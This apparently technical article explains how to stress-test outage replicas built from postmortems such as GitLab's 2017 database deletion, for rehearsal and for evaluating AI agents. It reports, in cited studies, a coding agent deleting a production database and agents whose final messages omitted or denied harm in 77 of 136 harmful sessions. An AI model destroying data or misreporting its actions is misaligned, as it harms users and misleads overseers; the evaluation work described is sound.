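# Testing whether a rebuilt outage depends on the details its builder invented

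## What an outage replica is and why parts of it are invented

When an online service fails badly, the organisation that runs it often publishes a postmortem, a report of what happened and why. An outage replica, or replica for short, is a runnable sandbox built from such a report. It consists of a few machines or containers, with no connection to any live service, in which a person or a program can repeat the original mistake. Engineers can use a replica to rehearse a recovery or try out a fix. Researchers can use one to test whether an AI agent takes the step that brought the real system down.

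People write postmortems for customers and other engineers, seldom for a reader who wants to rebuild the system, so they include the facts that explain the failure and leave out most of the rest. But a replica built in a sandbox needs a hostname for every machine, a version for every program and some rows for every database, so its builder invents whatever the postmortem doesn't supply. Anyone who relies on the replica therefore has to ask whether the outage would still occur, and still be avoidable, if the builder had invented different details.

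### GitLab's database deletion

On the evening of 31 January 2017, GitLab, which hosts software projects on GitLab.com, deleted most of its production database. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) is more detailed than most postmortems, which makes it a good running example.

GitLab.com ran on a single PostgreSQL database. The primary server, db1.cluster.gitlab.com, handled all the load. A secondary, db2.cluster.gitlab.com, stood ready to take over and kept a running copy by reading the primary's write-ahead log, which records every change. That evening the load on db1 rose sharply, partly because of spam and partly because a background job was trying to remove the account of a GitLab employee whom a troll had reported for abuse. The secondary fell behind, and db1 discarded parts of the log that db2 had not yet read. GitLab kept no archive of the log, so someone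 had to restart the copy by hand, by emptying db2's data directory and copying the whole database from db1 with a tool called pg_basebackup.

An engineer emptied the directory and started pg_basebackup, which could not connect because db1 allowed too few replication connections. The engineers raised that limit (max_wal_senders) from 3 to 32, but PostgreSQL would not restart until they also cut max_connections from 8000 to 2000. The tool then hung without printing anything. This is normal while it waits for the primary to begin sending data, but neither GitLab's runbooks nor the official documentation made that clear. At about 23:30 UTC, an engineer who suspected that the earlier attempts had left files on db2 meant to wipe the data directory there again, but ran the deletion on db1 instead. The engineer stopped it after a second or two, but about 300 GB had already been deleted.

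With db2 empty as well, GitLab turned to its backups. A daily job was supposed to export the database with a tool called pg_dump and upload the result to Amazon's S3 storage, but the S3 bucket was empty. The job ran on an application server. GitLab's installation package contained the PostgreSQL tools in versions 9.2 and 9.6 and chose between them by reading a version file in the database's data directory. An application server has no such directory, so the package defaulted to 9.2, and every run failed with an error because the database ran 9.6. The server sent emails about the errors, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they weren't signed as DMARC, an email authentication standard, requires. The servers ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which also offers disk snapshots, but GitLab had turned these on for its file servers and not its database servers.

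The remaining copy was a snapshot that an engineer had taken by hand at about 17:20 to test load balancing in the staging environment. Copying it back from slow staging disks took around 18 hours. GitLab lost every database change made after 17:20, which it estimated affected at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 user accounts. The code repositories were on other storage and survived. Even this careful document contradicts itself in places, such as when it puts the end of the lost period at midnight in one passage and at 23:30 in another.

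### The harmful action and the safe action

A replica of that night needs two scripts. The harmful action is the scripted step that led to the outage, here the deletion of the data directory on db1. Saying that this action "fails" in a replica means that it causes the documented outage, which is what the builder wants. The safe action is a scripted alternative that should reach the same operational goal without the outage. GitLab's engineers wanted db2 replicating again, so the safe action clears the directory on db2 and then leaves pg_basebackup running through its silent wait, which GitLab (2017) put at up to ten minutes in a shorter post on 1 February. A script that does nothing would also spare db1, but it does not count as a safe action because db2 would still not be replicating.

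The documented cause is the condition to which the postmortem attributes the outage. GitLab's postmortem gives two. The site went down because someone removed the primary's data directory, and it stayed down for so long because the pg_dump backups did not exist and nobody had enabled disk snapshots for the database servers. A builder has to decide early which of these the replica should show. If the replica's bucket contains a good backup, deleting db1's data still takes the site down, but the failed recovery that takes up half of GitLab's account never happens.

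### Documented, implied and invented details

Every detail in the finished sandbox is documented, implied or invented. A documented detail is a fact about the failed system stated in the postmortem or another source from the time. An implied detail follows from stated facts, though no source states it. An invented detail is a value the builder had to choose because no source states or implies it.

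| Detail of the GitLab replica | Value | Kind | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Database hosts | db1 and db2 in cluster.gitlab.com | Documented | Postmortem |
| Database and backup tool | PostgreSQL 9.6 and pg_dump 9.2 | Documented | Postmortem |
| Data directory | /var/opt/gitlab/postgresql/data | Documented | Post of 1 February only |
| Minor release of the database | 9.6.0 or 9.6.1 | Implied | PostgreSQL's release dates |
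| Filesystem on db1 | ext4, say | Invented | Builder |
| Exact deletion command | rm -rf, say | Invented | Builder |
| Name of the server that ran the backups | app-01, say | Invented | Builder |
| Amount of old log that db1 kept | 1 GB, say | Invented | Builder |

A builder should look for a second source before inventing anything. GitLab's postmortem omits the path of the data directory, as well as two figures that GitLab gave in its 1 February post: db2 was about 4 GB behind when the engineers began to repair it, and only about 4.5 GB of db1's data survived the deletion. Someone who had read only the postmortem would have invented all three details. A second source can also conflict with the first. The 1 February post puts the replication alarm at 22:00 UTC, an hour earlier than the postmortem does.

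Release dates narrow down the minor release. According to PostgreSQL's *Release Notes* (2017), version 9.6.2 came out on 9 February 2017, nine days after the outage, and PostgreSQL's *Release Notes* (2016) date 9.6.1 to 27 October 2016. GitLab must therefore have been running 9.6.0 or 9.6.1. The choice between those two is still an invention, though a small one. Other inferences are less reliable. According to the postmortem, the staging disks delivered around 60 megabits per second and the copy took around 18 hours. A builder who worked out the size of the database from those figures would get nearly 490 GB, but the post of 1 February gives it as around 300 GB.

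### How much reports leave out

GitLab's postmortem is unusually detailed. Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *CloudIR-Bench*, considered nine cloud providers' public incident archives for a dataset and dropped three (CircleCI, Notion and Alibaba Cloud) because most of their reports had too little detail about the root cause and the remedy. Many raw entries in the remaining archives were brief notes that the problem was over.

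*SLS-BENCH* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) gives the best count of how many reports could support a reconstruction. The three work at Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, and wanted realistic logs for testing how well language models summarise an incident. They collected 343 public reports, or 289 after removing duplicates. A language model then checked each report against seven requirements, including named components with their roles, an ordered account of events and at least two symptoms specific enough to appear in a log. Ninety reports (31%) passed. The filter rejected the other 199, some for too little detail and others because they were status updates, security incidents or failures confined to one machine.

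Even the 90 good reports often lacked a full list of components, the traffic between them, or what each component writes to its log and when, all of which were needed to generate the logs. A language model inferred the missing details from the context and wrote them into a structured file, which Iakovlev and colleagues call an incident model. The format requires a number for every request rate and delay, whether or not the original engineers mentioned one. In the file for a 2016 outage at Buildkite, a service that builds and tests software, customers log in to the dashboard 120 times a minute, and three hosts named dash-1, dash-2 and dash-3 serve them.

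As a safeguard, a second language model pass checks the incident model against the source report. This verifier checks whether the incident model is faithful to the stated facts, and whether the inferred parts are plausible and fit together. If it finds a fault, the draft goes back for revision, and a draft is accepted only after ten clean checks in a row. To test the verifiers, the researchers planted violations by hand in 50 accepted incident models, 50 accepted log-writing programs and 50 accepted reference summaries. The verifiers caught 98% of the violations. That is a good result, but it pools the three types, and only the incident models are compared with the source report.

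### Why plausible is weaker than harmless

An invented value is plausible if a competent engineer would believe it of the system. It is harmless if the outage comes out the same when another plausible value replaces it. A reader, human or machine, can judge plausibility by looking at the value but cannot reliably judge harmlessness that way, because it depends on what the software does when it runs. A verifier makes no error by its own standard when it passes a believable value that the outage depends on, and the 98% has no bearing on such values.

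This hardly matters for SLS-Bench. Its incident model contains a timeline of the failure, and the program that writes the logs follows that timeline, so no choice of hostname or traffic rate can stop the failure from appearing. In a replica, the outage must result from real software reacting to a real command, so an unlucky choice can prevent it.

Suppose GitLab had disclosed only that its backup tool, pg_dump, and its database were of different major versions. A builder could pair an old tool with a new database or a new tool with an old database, and a reviewer would accept either. But *Re: pg_dump of a v8.3.4 -> v9.0.1* (Klaver, 2011), a mailing list post, quotes PostgreSQL's documentation as saying that pg_dump can read servers older than itself but refuses those of a newer major version. The backup bucket therefore stays empty with the old tool, but the new tool adds a backup every night,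 and the replica no longer reproduces GitLab's failed recovery.

GitLab published those version numbers, but the builder invented the filesystem on db1, and that choice could also matter. The engineer stopped the deletion after a second or two, when nearly all the data was already gone. If the builder scripts that interruption to match the real outage, the amount of data left depends on how fast the replica's filesystem deletes files. On a slow enough filesystem, most of the database might survive.

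Invented details can also make the safe action fail, sometimes only in combination. GitLab did not report in either of its accounts how much old log db1 kept or how fast the database was changing, so the builder has to invent both. Heavy traffic or little retained log is harmless alone, but together they may make db2 fall behind again as soon as the fresh copy finishes, leaving an engineer who did everything right without a working secondary. An effect that appears only when two or more details take particular values together is called an interaction, and a builder who changes one value at a time can miss it.

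### Testing the inventions, and what people do at present

The remedy is to build the replica more than once. The first version that works is the baseline. A variant is a copy of the baseline in which one or more invented details have other plausible values and the documented details are unchanged. A variant reproduces if the harmful action causes the documented outage in it and the safe action does not. The reproduction rate is the share of tested variants that reproduce. Each run also needs a mechanism check, a test that the outage happened through the documented chain of events. For example, a run in which db1 stops because its disk has filled up fails the check even though the site is down, because GitLab's outage had a different cause.

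No published study appears to have run this test on outage replicas. The closest work concerns incidents that AI agents caused. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 of these incidents as 108 sandboxes, including the deletion of a customer's production database by Replit's coding agent. Nearly every sandbox has a matched control that lacks only the hazard blamed in the report. Before any model is tested, a scripted reckless policy must cause the harm in the incident version and in no control, and a scripted careful policy must cause no harm. Where the report omits a detail, the builders fill in a neutral default and mark it as such. These checks cover the harmful and the safe action, but with only one set of invented details.

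Two of their results suggest that the invented details matter. In the first, a different model rebuilt 11 incidents from the written records without seeing the existing versions. Agents caused harm in 11 of 30 sessions in the new builds and 11 of 33 in the old ones, but the two versions agreed on whether the harm recurred in only 6 of the 11 incidents. Some of that disagreement must be chance, because an agent can act differently in each session and each build had only about three sessions. One of the new builds also never passed its checks. Chance is a less likely explanation for the second result. Eleven sandboxes in which current models had done no harm lacked a product detail that the incident report had omitted, such as whether the chat window displays images in the agent's reply. Once the builders added the missing detail, the harm recurred in 8 of the 11, in some cases only with an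 older model.

Other projects address parts of this problem. The pipeline in *CoArena* (2026) turns failed runs of computer-using agents into test environments and accepts one only if the failure recurs on replay and a reference run passes, but it starts from a saved snapshot of the machine, which leaves much less to invent. Benchmarks of live repair work, such as *Incident-Arena* (2026), which has adjustable faults, and *SREGym* (2026), are designed to test the agent, not the faithfulness of a rebuilt outage. In *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, Solozobov (2026) presents a method that returns a verdict of insufficiency when the evidence about an agent's decision falls short, rather than filling the gap with something plausible. Anyone who needs a system that runs has to fill the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that a future version of their work could fill in the missing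 context in many plausible ways and run each one.

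## Listing the invented details and the values each could have had

Before making any variants, the builder needs to list the invented details and the values each could have had. A detail ledger is a table with one row per detail. Each row gives the baseline value, its source (or the word "invented"), the range of plausible alternatives, the reason for that range, and the other details the value constrains. Documented details also get rows because they often limit the values the invented ones could have had.

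### Filling in the ledger

The builder should compile the ledger from the finished sandbox, not from the postmortem or memory. People remember the hostnames they made up but not the hundreds of values an installer chose for them. Most of the invented details are in the setup scripts, configuration files, test data and list of installed packages. PostgreSQL can also list every setting it is running with and show which are defaults.

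Testers should write down the alternative values and the reasons for them before running any variant, because someone who already knows which values break the replica can easily dismiss those values as implausible.

Eight rows for a replica of GitLab's 2017 outage could look like this:

| Detail | Baseline value | Source | Plausible alternatives | Reason for the range | What it constrains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
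| Database version | 9.6.1 | Implied by release dates | 9.6.0 | 9.6.2 came out after the outage | Default settings |
| max_connections on db1 | 8000, then 2000 | Postmortem | None | Documented | Semaphore sets needed; upper limit of max_wal_senders |
| Limit on semaphore sets | 128 | Invented | 126 to 500 | db1 started with 2000 connections but not with 8000 | Linux kernel version |
| wal_keep_segments on db1 | 64 (1 GB) | Invented | 0 to 255 | db2 was 4 GB behind, and db1 had discarded log that it needed | How heavy the traffic can be before db2 falls behind again |
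| Filesystem on db1 | ext4 | Invented | XFS | GitLab took LVM snapshots, and both are common on LVM volumes | How much data survives the deletion |
| Name of the backup server | app-01 | Invented | worker01, app7 | GitLab's other hosts included db1 and nfs-share01 | Scripts that select hosts by name |
| Age at which old backups disappear | 7 days | Invented | 1 day to 4 months | The bucket was empty | Date of the move to 9.6 |
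| Number of application servers | 2 | Invented | 3 to 20 | GitLab mentions several; 20 is a guess | Connections open to db1 |

Some of these ranges come from simple arithmetic. PostgreSQL's processes coordinate through semaphores, which are counters that Linux allocates in sets. The manuals for PostgreSQL 9.5 and PostgreSQL 10 give the same minimum for the number of sets, so it should hold for 9.6 too:

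sets = (max_connections + autovacuum_max_workers + max_worker_processes + 5) / 16, rounded up

The two worker settings default to 3 and 8, so 8000 connections need 501 semaphore sets and 2000 need 126. GitLab's server reported too many semaphores at 8000 and started at 2000, so its limit was between 126 and 500 sets. According to the Linux manual page *semget(2)*, the default limit was 128 before kernel 3.19 and has been 32,000 since. The old default fits GitLab's account, whereas db1 would have started at 8000 under the new one.

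However, GitLab had been using 8000 for almost a year, and db1 must have started at least once in that time, if only for the move to version 9.6. Perhaps someone had raised the limit by hand and a reboot had undone the change. Or perhaps the old server process had not released its 501 sets when the new one tried to start, in which case the limit could have been as high as about 1,000. The ledger should note both explanations, because the range depends on which is right.

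The range for wal_keep_segments, the minimum number of old log files that the primary keeps for its secondary, is better supported. Each file is 16 MB according to PostgreSQL's manual, so db2's 4 GB lag equals 256 files. If db1 had been set to keep that many, it would still have had what db2 needed. The default was zero in the release before 9.6, but even at zero the server keeps some log, depending on when it last wrote its changes to the main data files.

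The age at which backups are deleted also has a limit. GitLab deleted old backups automatically "after some time" and found the bucket empty. Version 9.6 of the database came out at the end of September 2016, so if the backups worked until the move to 9.6, the last good one was at most four months old. The deletion age must therefore be under four months. It must also be shorter than the time since the move, or the replica's bucket will contain a usable backup.

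All of these inferences use the outage as evidence, which is legitimate because they rest on events GitLab reported. Dropping a value only because the replica didn't fail with it would be circular.

### Versions

No software version in the rebuild can be newer than the outage, but organisations rarely install software on the day it is released. According to *2023-03-08 incident* (Bernaille, 2023), Datadog, which sells monitoring software, began testing Ubuntu Linux 22.04 two months after its April 2022 release and began putting it into production five months after that. A builder who knows how long an organisation usually waits can narrow the range of possible versions.

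The setup script also has to name the exact minor release of PostgreSQL. EDB's *Dataloss at GitLab* (2017), which a PostgreSQL developer posted the day after the deletion, mentions a bug that could make replication hang for up to a minute, with a fix due in the next 9.6 release. The developer wasn't sure the bug had affected GitLab. Anyone who installs "PostgreSQL 9.6" from a package manager today will get the last release in that series, which includes this fix and several years of others.

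Sometimes a failure depends entirely on which version of a program is running. Datadog runs its programs on Kubernetes, a system that spreads containers over many machines, called nodes. The containers run in small groups called pods. On each node, a networking plugin called Cilium adds rules that tell Linux where to send the pods' traffic. Systemd-networkd, which is part of the systemd software that comes with Ubuntu, manages the node's own network settings. From systemd version 248 onwards, it deletes any routing rules it doesn't recognise when it starts.

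On 7 March 2023 Ubuntu published a security patch for systemd. Datadog's nodes installed it automatically between 06:00 and 07:00 UTC the next morning. The installation restarted systemd-networkd, which had not happened before on a running Ubuntu 22.04 node. On the 22.04 nodes, which had systemd 249, the restart deleted Cilium's rules, and more than 60% of Datadog's machines lost their network connections. The rest of the fleet, less than a tenth, ran Ubuntu 20.04 with systemd 245, where a similar patch restarted systemd-networkd without doing harm.

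If Datadog had disclosed only that an Ubuntu security update caused the outage, a builder could reasonably have chosen either Ubuntu 20.04 or 22.04. A replica on 20.04 would have kept working after the update, however carefully the builder had made the rest of it.

Reddit's outage six days later also depended on a software version. Gergely's *Interesting Learnings from Outages (Real-World Engineering Challenges #10)* reports that Reddit was upgrading a cluster (a group of nodes under common management) from Kubernetes 1.23 to 1.24 when the site went down for 314 minutes. iximiuz Labs' *Incident file*, a lesson for Kubernetes learners, explains that Kubernetes used to give the nodes that manage a cluster a label ending in "master". Years earlier, engineers had configured Calico, the networking plugin on Reddit's oldest cluster, to use that label to select its route reflectors, the nodes that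 told all the others how to reach each pod. The upgrade removed the label, so Calico's selection matched no nodes and the pods could no longer reach one another.

Only the upgrade from 1.23 to 1.24 removes the old label from nodes. *Upcoming notable changes in kubeadm 1.24* (Ivanov, 2022), written by a maintainer of Kubernetes' installation tool, announced the removal and said that the replacement label, ending in "control-plane", had been available since 1.20. An upgrade from 1.22 to 1.23 leaves the old label in place, and a cluster going from 1.24 to 1.25 has already lost it. Dates can't show which upgrade was involved, because 1.26 was already out by March 2023.

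Even an exact version number may not determine the behaviour. A patch in *kubernetes* by Gauld, an engineer at Wind River, reversed the label change in the company's own build of 1.24, so Reddit's upgrade would have been harmless there. The systemd developers copied their change back into version 247, so a builder can't assume that every release before 248 is safe. The ledger should therefore record who built the package and its full package version.

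Release notes can also mislead. Kubernetes (2022) announced that new clusters will no longer get the old label, which could suggest that upgraded clusters keep it. Ivanov's message does not exempt upgraded clusters. The builder should run the upgrade and check the labels.

### Settings

For a setting that no source mentions, the vendor's default is the obvious first choice, but software can have several vendors. GitLab described 3 as the default for max_wal_senders, the limit on replication connections. The PostgreSQL manual for the releases just before 9.6 gives the default as zero, which turns replication off. A source code change made 17 days before the outage raised it to 10 for a later version (Hagander, 2017, *pgsql*). The 3 must have come from somewhere else, perhaps GitLab's own installation package.

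If GitLab had written only "the default", a builder might have tried 0, 3 or 10. With 0, db2 could never have replicated at all. With 10, pg_basebackup might never have run out of connections. Even with the documented value of 3, the builder has to invent a reason the connections ran out, since db2 had stopped replicating and there should have been a free connection for a single copy. Earlier attempts that had hung may have been using them up.

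The ledger should also include values that people use in production, even strange ones. PostgreSQL's default for max_connections is 100, and a builder asked for a generous alternative might say 500. GitLab had set it to 8000, which it later called far too high. Other postmortems, bug reports and published configuration files are better guides to such values than a builder's intuition.

Defaults can also involve chance. Datadog's nodes followed Ubuntu's standard schedule, which downloads updates twice a day, at 06:00 and 18:00 UTC, each time after a random delay of up to 12 hours. Bernaille estimates that the patch reached Google Cloud's nodes at 18:50 on 7 March. If the delays were spread evenly, about 7% of those nodes checked too early to get it that evening. In a replica with a single node, the builder has to fix the delay, or the outage will occasionally fail to appear by chance.

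### Names, paths and data volumes

Hostnames and paths should be harmless unless a script or a person reads them or a pattern matches them. The builder can check for scripts and patterns by searching the replica's scripts and configuration files for every invented name and any wildcard that would match it. iximiuz Labs points out that searching Reddit's configuration for the old label would have found the line that caused the outage in seconds. A path mattered at GitLab, where the installation package chose its PostgreSQL tools by looking in the data directory. If the builder copies that directory to the backup server for convenience, the backups will work.

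After the outage, GitLab planned to change the command prompt on all its servers so that engineers could more easily see which one they were on. In a replica, the wording of the old prompt is an invented detail. It doesn't affect a scripted deletion, but it could affect an AI agent or a person rehearsing the repair.

For data volumes, the ledger needs a range and a reason for each end. The best evidence is usually the organisation's other writing from the same months, such as engineering posts, public dashboards and reports of smaller incidents. GitLab's *Database Outage on 2016/11/28 when project_authorizations had too much bloat* (2016) records a load above 400 on the database two months before the deletion. That reading was taken during another outage, so it belongs near the top of the range.

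### Combinations that could not have existed

Two values that are each plausible can be impossible together. According to PostgreSQL's manual, max_wal_senders, which limits replication connections, can't be higher than max_connections. A builder who cuts max_connections to 20 to fit the replica on a laptop therefore can't keep the 32 replication connections GitLab documented. systemd 249 has a setting that stops systemd-networkd from deleting other programs' rules, but version 245, which ships with Ubuntu 20.04, does not, so a variant that combines the setting with Ubuntu 20.04 wouldn't match any real system.

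The last column of the ledger is for catching these cases. The builder writes each entry as a rule, and a script rejects any variant that breaks one. Choosing values in order also helps, starting with the details that constrain the most others. For a Datadog replica, the builder would start with the cloud provider, because Datadog ran Cilium in a different mode on each of its three clouds, and the mode determines which routing rules exist to be deleted. Pods needed their own routing rules to send traffic on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, but not on Google's.

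Nodes dropped off the network on all three clouds for another reason. Linux normally checks its rule for traffic addressed to the machine itself before all others. Cilium replaces that rule with a copy that Linux checks later. When systemd-networkd deleted the copy, nothing restored the original. A variant with a networking plugin that leaves the original rule in place might lose its pods but keep its nodes.

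Some impossible combinations will get past the rules and show up only when a variant fails to start. The builder should record these as invalid, not as failures to reproduce the outage, and add the missing rule. The exception is a failure to start that the sources report, as when GitLab's database would not start with its connection limit set to 8000. Values that are merely unusual should stay in, because a rule against them would have excluded GitLab's 8000.

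### Structural inventions

The invented details that are easiest to overlook are which parts the replica has, how many there are, what runs where, and in what order things happen. For example, a server that the builder left out has no line in any configuration file. To find these details, the builder can draw the replica as built, draw the system as the sources describe it, and give each difference a row, including anything in the replica that the sources don't mention.

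Merging machines is a common example. To save memory, a builder might run GitLab's backup job on db1 instead of on a separate application server. The job would then find the data directory, and the backups would work.

The order of events matters just as much. Lê-Quôc (2023), in *2023-03-08 Incident*, explains that neither a new node nor a rebooted one shows Datadog's fault, because systemd-networkd normally starts before Cilium adds its rules. A replica that installs the update while building the machine, as most setup scripts do, will therefore not show the fault either. To reproduce it, the builder has to install an older systemd package, start Cilium, and then apply the patch. Lê-Quôc and iximiuz Labs, in a lesson on the outage, both write that systemd-networkd deleted routes, but Bernaille's later and more detailed account shows that it deleted the rules for choosing between routes.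 A script that deleted the routes would break the network in a different way.

The sandbox technology is a structural choice too. Containers use the kernel of the machine they run on, whatever Linux distribution is inside them, so a GitLab replica in containers on a modern computer will have the newer semaphore limit unless the builder sets a lower one. Simulators leave out more than containers do. In *Stop reading changelogs*, Morrison (2026) presented a simulator for testing Kubernetes upgrades and asked whether it could have reproduced Reddit's outage. Morrison listed networking among the things the simulator can't reproduce, so a simulated upgrade could show that a label had gone, but not that pods had lost contact with one another.

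Builders simplify for good reasons. Iakovlev and colleagues told their model to infer only the smallest part of each system needed to make sense of the failure, and the resulting logs contained fewer kinds of message than real ones. Each part left out of a replica should have its own row in the ledger, with a version that includes the part listed as the alternative.

### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

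If the range of alternatives is too narrow, the rebuild will pass even if it depends on the invented detail. Suppose again that Datadog had named only Ubuntu, and that the builder listed the minor updates of Ubuntu 22.04 as alternatives. These all contain systemd 249, so every variant would reproduce the outage, and the builder would learn nothing about 20.04. A ledger can have the same problem even with fifty rows of alternatives, if they are changes such as renamed hosts and new passwords that nobody expected to matter. For each step in the documented chain of events, the builder should ask which invented value might prevent it, and include that value if the organisation could have had it.

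If a range is too wide, some variants will fail to reproduce the outage for reasons that don't count against the replica. With wal_keep_segments at 1,000, db1 would keep 16 GB of log and db2 could have caught up by itself, but GitLab cannot have had that setting. Similarly, Reddit cannot have been running Kubernetes 1.27, which came out the month after its outage. Including such variants lowers the reproduction rate and makes a sound replica look fragile. Each end of a range needs its own reason, such as a release date, a limit in a manual, a reported event or a real system that used the value. If the only reason is a guess, the ledger should mark it as one, as it does for GitLab's 20 application servers.

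### A second opinion on the alternatives

When one language model both invents the details and proposes the alternatives, both are likely to reflect the same biases. Iakovlev and colleagues used a single model, GPT-5.2, to write and check their incident models, and it probably tends to accept the kinds of values it tends to write. For scoring, however, they added a second judge, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, partly to reduce bias towards one family of models. GPT-5.2 sometimes marked summaries down for harmless additions, while Sonnet more often missed real faults.

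The same precaution takes little work for a ledger. A second builder, or a model from a different developer, gets the sources and the names of the invented details but not the baseline values, and proposes a value and a range for each detail. Running the first model again is a poor substitute. An engineer who ran similar systems at the time is better than either, and more likely to suggest a value like 8000 connections. Where the proposals differ, the ledger should list both unless a documented fact rules one out.

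The second builder should also list the inventions in the sandbox from scratch, including structural ones, because the overlap between the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many both have missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. If one builder lists 40 inventions and the other 30, with 24 on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. Together the lists contain 46, so about four are still missing. The calculation assumes that the two builders worked independently and that all inventions are equally easy to notice. Two models with similar habits will tend to miss the same inventions, which makes the true number missing higher than the estimate.

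## Running the harmful and the safe action in every variant

Once the ledger is filled in, the tester can build variants and run both the harmful and the safe action in each. If a variant fails to reproduce the outage, the cause may be an invented detail that matters, a bug in a script, or data left over from an earlier run, so the procedure has to let the tester tell these causes apart.

### Scripts that take their values from the variant

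GitLab's postmortem names its database servers, so every variant of the replica keeps db1 and db2. Most postmortems don't name servers, so a builder might call the primary db1 in the baseline and pg-01 in a variant. If the harmful script still tries to delete the data on db1, it stops with an error, the database survives, and the outage appears to depend on a hostname.

A fixed name can also produce a false success. Suppose the GitLab replica's setup script starts the backup job by connecting to app-01, but in one variant that server is named worker01. The connection fails, no backup reaches the bucket, and recovery fails just as GitLab described, but the cause is the wrong server name in the script.

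The remedy is to keep all of a variant's names, paths, sizes and versions in one file that the installer and both scripts read. The scripts then refer to roles such as "primary" and "backup server". *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for diagnosing cloud failures, defines its faults this way. Its template for misrouted traffic specifies only that a service's selector must differ from the labels on its pods. A program fills in the names and labels after inspecting the running cluster.

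Each script should also check its target before acting. It can query PostgreSQL to find out whether the server is a primary or a secondary and where its data directory is. The harmful script can confirm that it is on the primary and that the directory contains data, then record afterwards how much of the data is gone. If a check fails, the script exits with an error code reserved for failed checks, and the tester records a script error instead of a result.

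Durations need the same care. A script that stops the deletion when 98.5% of the data is gone, as at GitLab, causes the documented loss in every variant, so it can't show whether the filesystem matters. A script that stops the deletion after two seconds can show this if the replica holds enough data for the full deletion to take longer. The safe script must allow for pg_basebackup's silent wait of up to ten minutes before copying starts, or it may quit too early.

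Variants should differ only in their values, not in their steps. A builder who sees the safe action fail under heavy traffic may be tempted to add a line that makes db1 keep more log. The variant would then pass, and the tester would lose the evidence that the safe action depends on an invented setting.

### The four outcomes

The tester runs the harmful action in one fresh copy of the variant and the safe action in another. The safe action goes wrong if it causes the outage or fails to reach its goal.

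| Harmful action | Safe action | Meaning | Example from a GitLab replica |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causes the outage | Works | The variant reproduces | Deleting db1's data takes the site down and no backup exists; clearing db2 instead restores replication |
| Causes the outage | Goes wrong | The environment may be broken | A wrong password keeps the website from reaching the database in both runs |
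| Does not cause it | Works | The hazard is absent | The backup job runs on db1, so the bucket holds a good backup |
| Does not cause it | Goes wrong | The lesson is reversed | The variant file swaps the two roles, so the safe script wipes the live database |

When both actions go wrong, the tester should check whether the site was healthy before either script started. If it was, the environment may be fine and the safe action may be unsafe with these values, as it would be with heavy traffic and little retained log.

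When neither action goes wrong, the first check is whether the harmful action took place. If the data is gone from db1 but the site recovers quickly from a backup, the variant lacks the documented cause. The results should include the invented detail responsible, even if the builder thought it trivial.

A reversed lesson is most often a labelling mistake, as in the table. If the labels are correct, it is the most serious of the four results, because anyone who rehearsed in that variant would learn to take the harmful action.

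Variants that don't build need a separate count. If 15 of 20 variants reproduce the outage, three don't and two fail to build, the reproduction rate is 15 out of 18, or 83%, with two reported as not built. Counting those two as failures to reproduce would lower the rate to 75%, even though they provide no evidence about the outage. The tester should also check which values the missing variants share. If they were the only variants that used XFS, the 83% doesn't cover XFS.

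Some builds fail for temporary reasons, such as an unreachable package server, and the tester can retry them. The benchmark *Incident-Arena* fixed its retry policy before the evaluation and retried only failures of the infrastructure or the test software. Without such a rule, it is easy to rerun only the variants with disappointing results.

### Checking the mechanism

A monitor that checks only whether users have lost data can report a full disk as GitLab's outage. If a variant gives db1 a small disk and makes it keep a lot of old log, PostgreSQL eventually stops accepting writes, and comments that users post after that are missing. But the data directory is intact, and an engineer could fix the problem by freeing some space.

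To write a mechanism check that rejects such a run, the builder finds something a program can observe at each step in the documented chain of events.

| Step in GitLab's account | What the check looks for |
| --- | --- |
| db2 can't catch up | db1 no longer has the log that db2 needs |
| Someone deletes the primary's data | Nearly all files have gone from db1's data directory, and the disk had free space beforehand |
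| The secondary can't take over | db2's data directory holds no usable database |
| The backups had been failing | The backup job ran and pg_dump stopped with a version error |
| Nobody noticed | The mail server rejected the error emails |
| The standard restore fails | The bucket contains no backup |

The full-disk run fails at the second step. A run in which the backup job never started fails at the fourth step, although its bucket is as empty as GitLab's was.

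Wang, Yu and colleagues built a similar check into their benchmark. Before accepting a fault, a verifier confirms that the cause is active at the intended component, that the component has failed in the expected way and that any wider symptom has appeared. Kubernetes sometimes hides a fault by repairing or avoiding it. For example, marking one node off limits doesn't stop a new pod from starting if another node has room. Of 800 candidate faults, the pipeline rejected 46 because they produced no stable or diagnosable symptoms.

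However, their pipeline corrects each failed case up to three times, and a correction can strengthen the disturbance or change the operating values. That is reasonable for producing working test cases, but in a sensitivity test it would hide whether the outcome depends on the invented values, because the pipeline would adjust those same values. The tester should record the first valid result and treat any corrected version as a new variant.

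These checks should examine the state of the system rather than the wording of messages, since wording can change between releases. *Incident-Arena* doesn't grade whether agents name the right fault, partly because checks that matched text patterns proved brittle. An agent's own account is even less reliable. Wang and colleagues, who rebuilt incidents caused by AI agents, found that one model's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. They used code to determine whether harm had occurred from the final state of the files, records and sent mail. In *Executable Ground Truth*, Dhatri C and Yashwanth likewise test an agent's repair by rerunning the failure end to end, with no language model as judge.

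### Doing nothing, and removing the cause

Two controls help the tester interpret the results. In the first, the tester starts the variant, takes neither action, and waits as long as the longer of the two scripts takes to run. The GitLab replica's site should stay up, and db2 should still not be replicating. If the site goes down anyway, the harmful action isn't needed for the outage. If the software reports that db2 has recovered, the test for the safe action's goal is wrong.

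When the safe action is to do nothing, the tester may have to prepare the replica first. In a replica of the Datadog outage, for example, the harmful action is installing a security update, and Ubuntu will install it automatically unless the tester turns automatic updates off.

Mistakes in goal tests are common enough to justify the extra run. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examines τ-bench, which tests agents on customer service tasks. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the software counted an empty reply as a correct refusal. An agent that returned nothing scored 38%, more than an agent based on GPT-4o.

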